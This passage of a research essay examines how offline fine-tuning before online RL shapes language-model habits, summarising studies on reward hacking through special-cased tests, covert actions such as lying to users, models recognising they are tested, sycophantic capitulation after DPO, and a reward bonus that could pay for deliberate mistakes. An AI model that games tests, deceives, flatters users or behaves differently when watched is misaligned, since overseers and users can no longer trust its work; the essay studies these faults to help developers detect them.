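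The simple model suggests why. If training in one environment would multiply the odds of a trick specific to that environment by 148, spreading the same amount of training over ten environments would multiply the odds of each one's trick by only about 1.6. The odds of a habit that earns extra reward in all ten would still rise by the full factor of 148. The framework from Apollo Research also predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This weakens the case for treating a rare fault in a warm-started model as harmless, especially if the fault would earn extra reward in every environment.

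### Habits from instructions that the developers later remove

One way to instill a habit is to generate responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, keep the good ones, and fine-tune on them with the instruction removed. The model learns to behave as if the instruction were still there. Under the terminology used for hints, these data are guided rather than strictly self-generated.

Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI* used this procedure to make a chat model less harmful. A model trained to be helpful first answered prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. It then criticized and revised each answer several times, each time using one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, without the critiques, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

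In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the one that better followed a principle. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the reward for online RL. Anthropic used the supervised stage to change the distribution of responses first, so that RL would need less exploration and a shorter run. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful model that had written the first drafts, but more harmful than one trained by RL on human judgments of harm. These comparisons don't measure how much RL time the supervised stage saved.

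OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment*, by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues in 2024, applied a similar procedure to models that reason before answering. The researchers put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in the prompt, and the model generated reasoning that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge with access to the policy filtered these responses. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses, so that it would learn to recall the policy without having it in the prompt. In the online stage, a judge with access to the policy scored new answers but was not given the reasoning, because the researchers did not want to reward reasoning for looking good.

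That paper does isolate the effect of the first stage, by comparing versions trained with safety data in the supervised stage only, in the RL stage only, in both and in neither. On safety tests, the version with both did best, the version with neither did worst, and the other two fell in between. So the warm start improved safety beyond what this amount of RL achieved alone. Some of that improvement could come from more safety training in total, since the version with both stages received the most data.

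*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) extended the method by using a policy against covert actions, such as lying to the user or secretly breaking a rule. In tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The drop is the combined effect of both stages. Part of it may not reflect a change in habits, because the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested.

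The same procedure can instill a bad habit even when every training response is acceptable. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues gave a model coding problems on which it could cheat, for example by writing code that special-cased a test. They added an instruction that encouraged cheating, sampled responses and removed every response in which the model cheated. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions. The model cheated more often after this training than before, even on problems from the same distribution as the training set.

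Their explanation is that the instruction had changed the reasoning as well as the code. Many of the surviving responses considered cheating and then solved the problem properly. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a response, so it taught the model to think about cheating more often, and some of those thoughts later led to cheating.

This can happen even if the filter removes every response that cheats. Suppose a model considers cheating in 10% of its responses and goes through with it in half of those, so it cheats 5% of the time. If the instruction makes it consider cheating in 60% of responses, and it still follows through in half of them, 70 of every 100 responses are honest, and 30 of those 70 consider cheating. A model that imitates the honest responses would consider cheating 43% of the time, up from 10%. The filtered data do teach restraint, since no response in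 them goes through with the cheat, but to cheat less than before, the model would have to follow through in under 12% of the cases where it considers cheating, down from half.

Unlike the scoring errors discussed earlier, this fault occurs even though the labels are correct. It is most likely when the developers' prompt encourages the unwanted reasoning. A plain warm start has no such prompt, and in the example above, filtering the model's ordinary responses would lower the share in which the model considers cheating from 10% to about 5%. But prompts that urge an agent to pass all tests at any cost are similar to the instruction in this experiment.

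### Sycophancy after Olmo 3's preference stage

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced an unintended habit through a complete public training pipeline. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that answers without long reasoning. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every tested model answered correctly, then objected to the answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

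The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO, then stayed about the same through online RL. This fits the middle column of the table above, assuming little of the online reward depended on whether the model stood by a correct answer under pressure.

About half of the DPO data were delta-learning pairs, which prefer Qwen3-32B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's. By the same test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 models on pairs from different teachers and found that the student's rate rose with

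$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ is the rate for the teacher that wrote the preferred responses and $s_R$ is the rate for the one that wrote the rejected responses. This quantity accounted for about three quarters of the variation among students.

The habit was nearly impossible to find by reading the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and just 11 involved a user correcting a fact. None showed the model giving in to a false objection. A judge found slightly less agreement with users in the preferred responses (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). Blank and colleagues also used the model's internal activations to find the pairs that seemed most responsible. Removing as many as 60,000 of them barely affected the habit, although this technique had worked on a different fault. About 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect,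 so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other objectives that contrast good and bad responses produced at least as much as DPO. The increase therefore depends on the objective as well as the data. Contrasting the two teachers' responses cancels an unfamiliar style they share, but it also amplifies any differences between them, including unwanted ones.

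These pairs came from other models, so the experiment doesn't show that self-generated pairs cause the same fault. Judging by the log-ratio of sycophancy rates in preferred and rejected responses, self-generated pairs would probably carry less risk. If one policy writes both responses, and 15% of those a judge prefers are sycophantic compared with 9% of those it rejects, the log-ratio is 0.5. For the two Qwen models, it is 3.1.

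A second pipeline offers some support. The official preference data for Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, came from a judge that chose among responses from many models, including the one being trained. Sycophancy fell slightly during training on this data, but more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with Qwen's delta-learning pairs. The variety of models, rather than the inclusion of the model's own responses, could explain the difference, since one very sycophantic model is less likely to write most of the preferred responses when many models contribute.

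A warm start on self-generated pairs could also repeat the fault, even without an outside teacher. If the rejected responses come from an early checkpoint of the same model, and the model has become more sycophantic since then, the pairs reward that change.

### Learning to correct a first attempt

Developers want language models to correct their own mistakes but have found this habit hard to instill offline. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve math problems, then to look for an error in its work and write a new solution. They didn't tell the model whether its first attempt was right. Before training, its second attempts were less accurate overall than its first.

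The researchers first tried fine-tuning the model on its own corrections, using two datasets. One held attempts in which the model had turned a wrong solution into a correct one. The other paired a wrong solution with a correct one that the model had written separately for the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were correct. SCoRe is their RL method. The table shows percentages of 500 test problems.

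| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus correct pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Assembled corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus correct pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

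Training only on successful corrections made the model spoil correct solutions even more often. The filter had removed every case in which the right choice was to leave the solution alone. Adding such cases prevented most of the damage but taught the model to change very little. In the fifth row, the second attempt never changed whether the solution was correct.

Kumar and colleagues identify a second cause, a mismatch between the mistakes in the data and those the trained model makes. As training on assembled corrections continued, the model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts and worse at correcting its own. A different Gemini model showed the same pattern in programming. Fine-tuning raised its success rate at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But on the HumanEval benchmark, where the model had to correct its own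 programs, the fine-tuned model's second attempts were 1.8 points worse than its first, while those of the model trained with SCoRe were 12.2 points better.

Ordinary online RL removes the mismatch by training the model on its current mistakes, but it didn't teach the model to correct them either. The first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them didn't widen. A model can earn full reward on its training problems by solving them on the first attempt and then repeating the answer, which was easier to learn than finding errors.

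SCoRe therefore prepares the model with an extra stage, which maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_2)\big] - \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $y_2$ is the second attempt and the penalty applies to the first attempt only. A large $\beta_2$ holds the first attempt close to the original model's, mistakes included. The model can then raise its reward only by writing a better second attempt. This improves its coverage of good corrections before the main stage trains both attempts together.

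The preparatory stage serves as a warm start, but it is itself online RL on fresh responses. Without it, second-attempt accuracy was 61.4% instead of 64.4%, and the gain over the first attempt was 2.2 points instead of 4.4. The difference in second-attempt accuracy is only 15 test problems, so its size is uncertain, but the experiment does isolate the effect of a preparatory stage. Replacing the main RL stage with rejection-sampling fine-tuning had a larger effect, lowering second-attempt accuracy to 58.4%.

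The main stage also adds a bonus of $\alpha\,(r(y_2) - r(y_1))$ to the reward, with $\alpha$ ideally above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the total reward is 3 for changing a wrong solution to a right one, 2 for two right solutions, 0 for two wrong ones, and −1 for changing a right solution to a wrong one. The bonus discourages the habit of repeating the first answer, but it could teach a worse one, because making a deliberate mistake and then correcting it earns more than being right twice. There was no sign of this on math, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

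### Readable reasoning

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 before online RL partly to make its reasoning easier to read, but later RL can undo this habit. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies reasoning that drifts into odd or seemingly nonsensical language. It proves that this drift can grow without limit under RL with a checker but not under supervised fine-tuning, and that developers cannot limit the drift without also limiting the expected reward.

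In Koller's experiments, drift arose specifically on new kinds of reasoning tasks, where the required behavior could not be elicited from the base model. A self-generated warm start might therefore preserve readable reasoning well on tasks that the model can already sometimes solve. But rejection sampling would find few or no correct responses to train on for the tasks where drift is most likely.

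### Finding an inherited fault

The most useful precaution is to run the same behavioral tests on the original model and again after the offline and online stages. Blank and colleagues could attribute the sycophancy to DPO only because they had all the checkpoints. Testing only the final model would have revealed the sycophancy but not its source, and developers might have focused on changing the online reward.

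These tests need many samples, because RL can amplify a rare habit. If none of 300 responses shows the habit, its true rate could still be 1%. In the simple model above, a habit that starts at 1% and raises reward can end up in 60% of responses. Prompts written to provoke the habit reveal it in fewer samples than ordinary prompts.

Developers can also estimate $\Delta$ before online training by comparing the rewards of responses with and without the habit. They should compare responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does, because otherwise a habit that is more common on easy prompts will appear to earn more reward. Detecting small differences requires many responses. For example, if 10% of responses show the habit and about half of all responses are correct, detecting a 5-point difference in pass rate takes roughly 4,400 responses.

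The blog post *Value Dynamics* reports that two measurements from the first round of such training predict where a value ends up: how much the candidate answers vary in that value, and how strongly the judge's preferences correlate with it. If the value scores and the judge's preferences are roughly normally distributed, choosing the best of eight answers shifts the average by about 1.42 times the standard deviation of the value scores times the correlation. With a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale and a correlation of 0.3, the first round moves the selected answers by about 0.85 points. For a warm start, developers can measure this shift before training by comparing the selected responses with all the sampled ones.

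First-round measurements can become inaccurate if the relation between the reward and the trait changes as the policy changes. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a judge's scores can pass a hidden trait to a student. In one Qwen run, the alignment between the training signal and the trait was −0.10 to −0.18 at first but reached +0.28 by step 79. In some runs, the relation changed because the reward had moved the student into a different kind of response. For example, one policy drifted towards smaller numbers, where the relation had the opposite sign. The measurement is therefore worth repeating during online training.

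Measuring motives requires a different kind of test, since two models can behave alike for different reasons. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a method that fine-tunes checkpoints on invented documents, which state that the grader favors one behavior and that users or another authority favor a different one. The researchers then check whose preferences each checkpoint follows. Later checkpoints from one RL run of o3 followed the grader's more than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) replicated the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after online RL and did not find this effect. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and their RL training differ greatly, but developers can't assume that online RL will create this habit, or that it won't.

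A check of the offline dataset should cover the reasoning as well as the answers. In the reward-hacking experiment, every answer was honest, but counting how often the kept responses discussed cheating would have revealed the problem before training. The same check would have missed the fault in the sycophancy data, because no individual response showed it. The warning sign there was the difference between the two models that wrote the pairs, which developers can find by testing those models directly.
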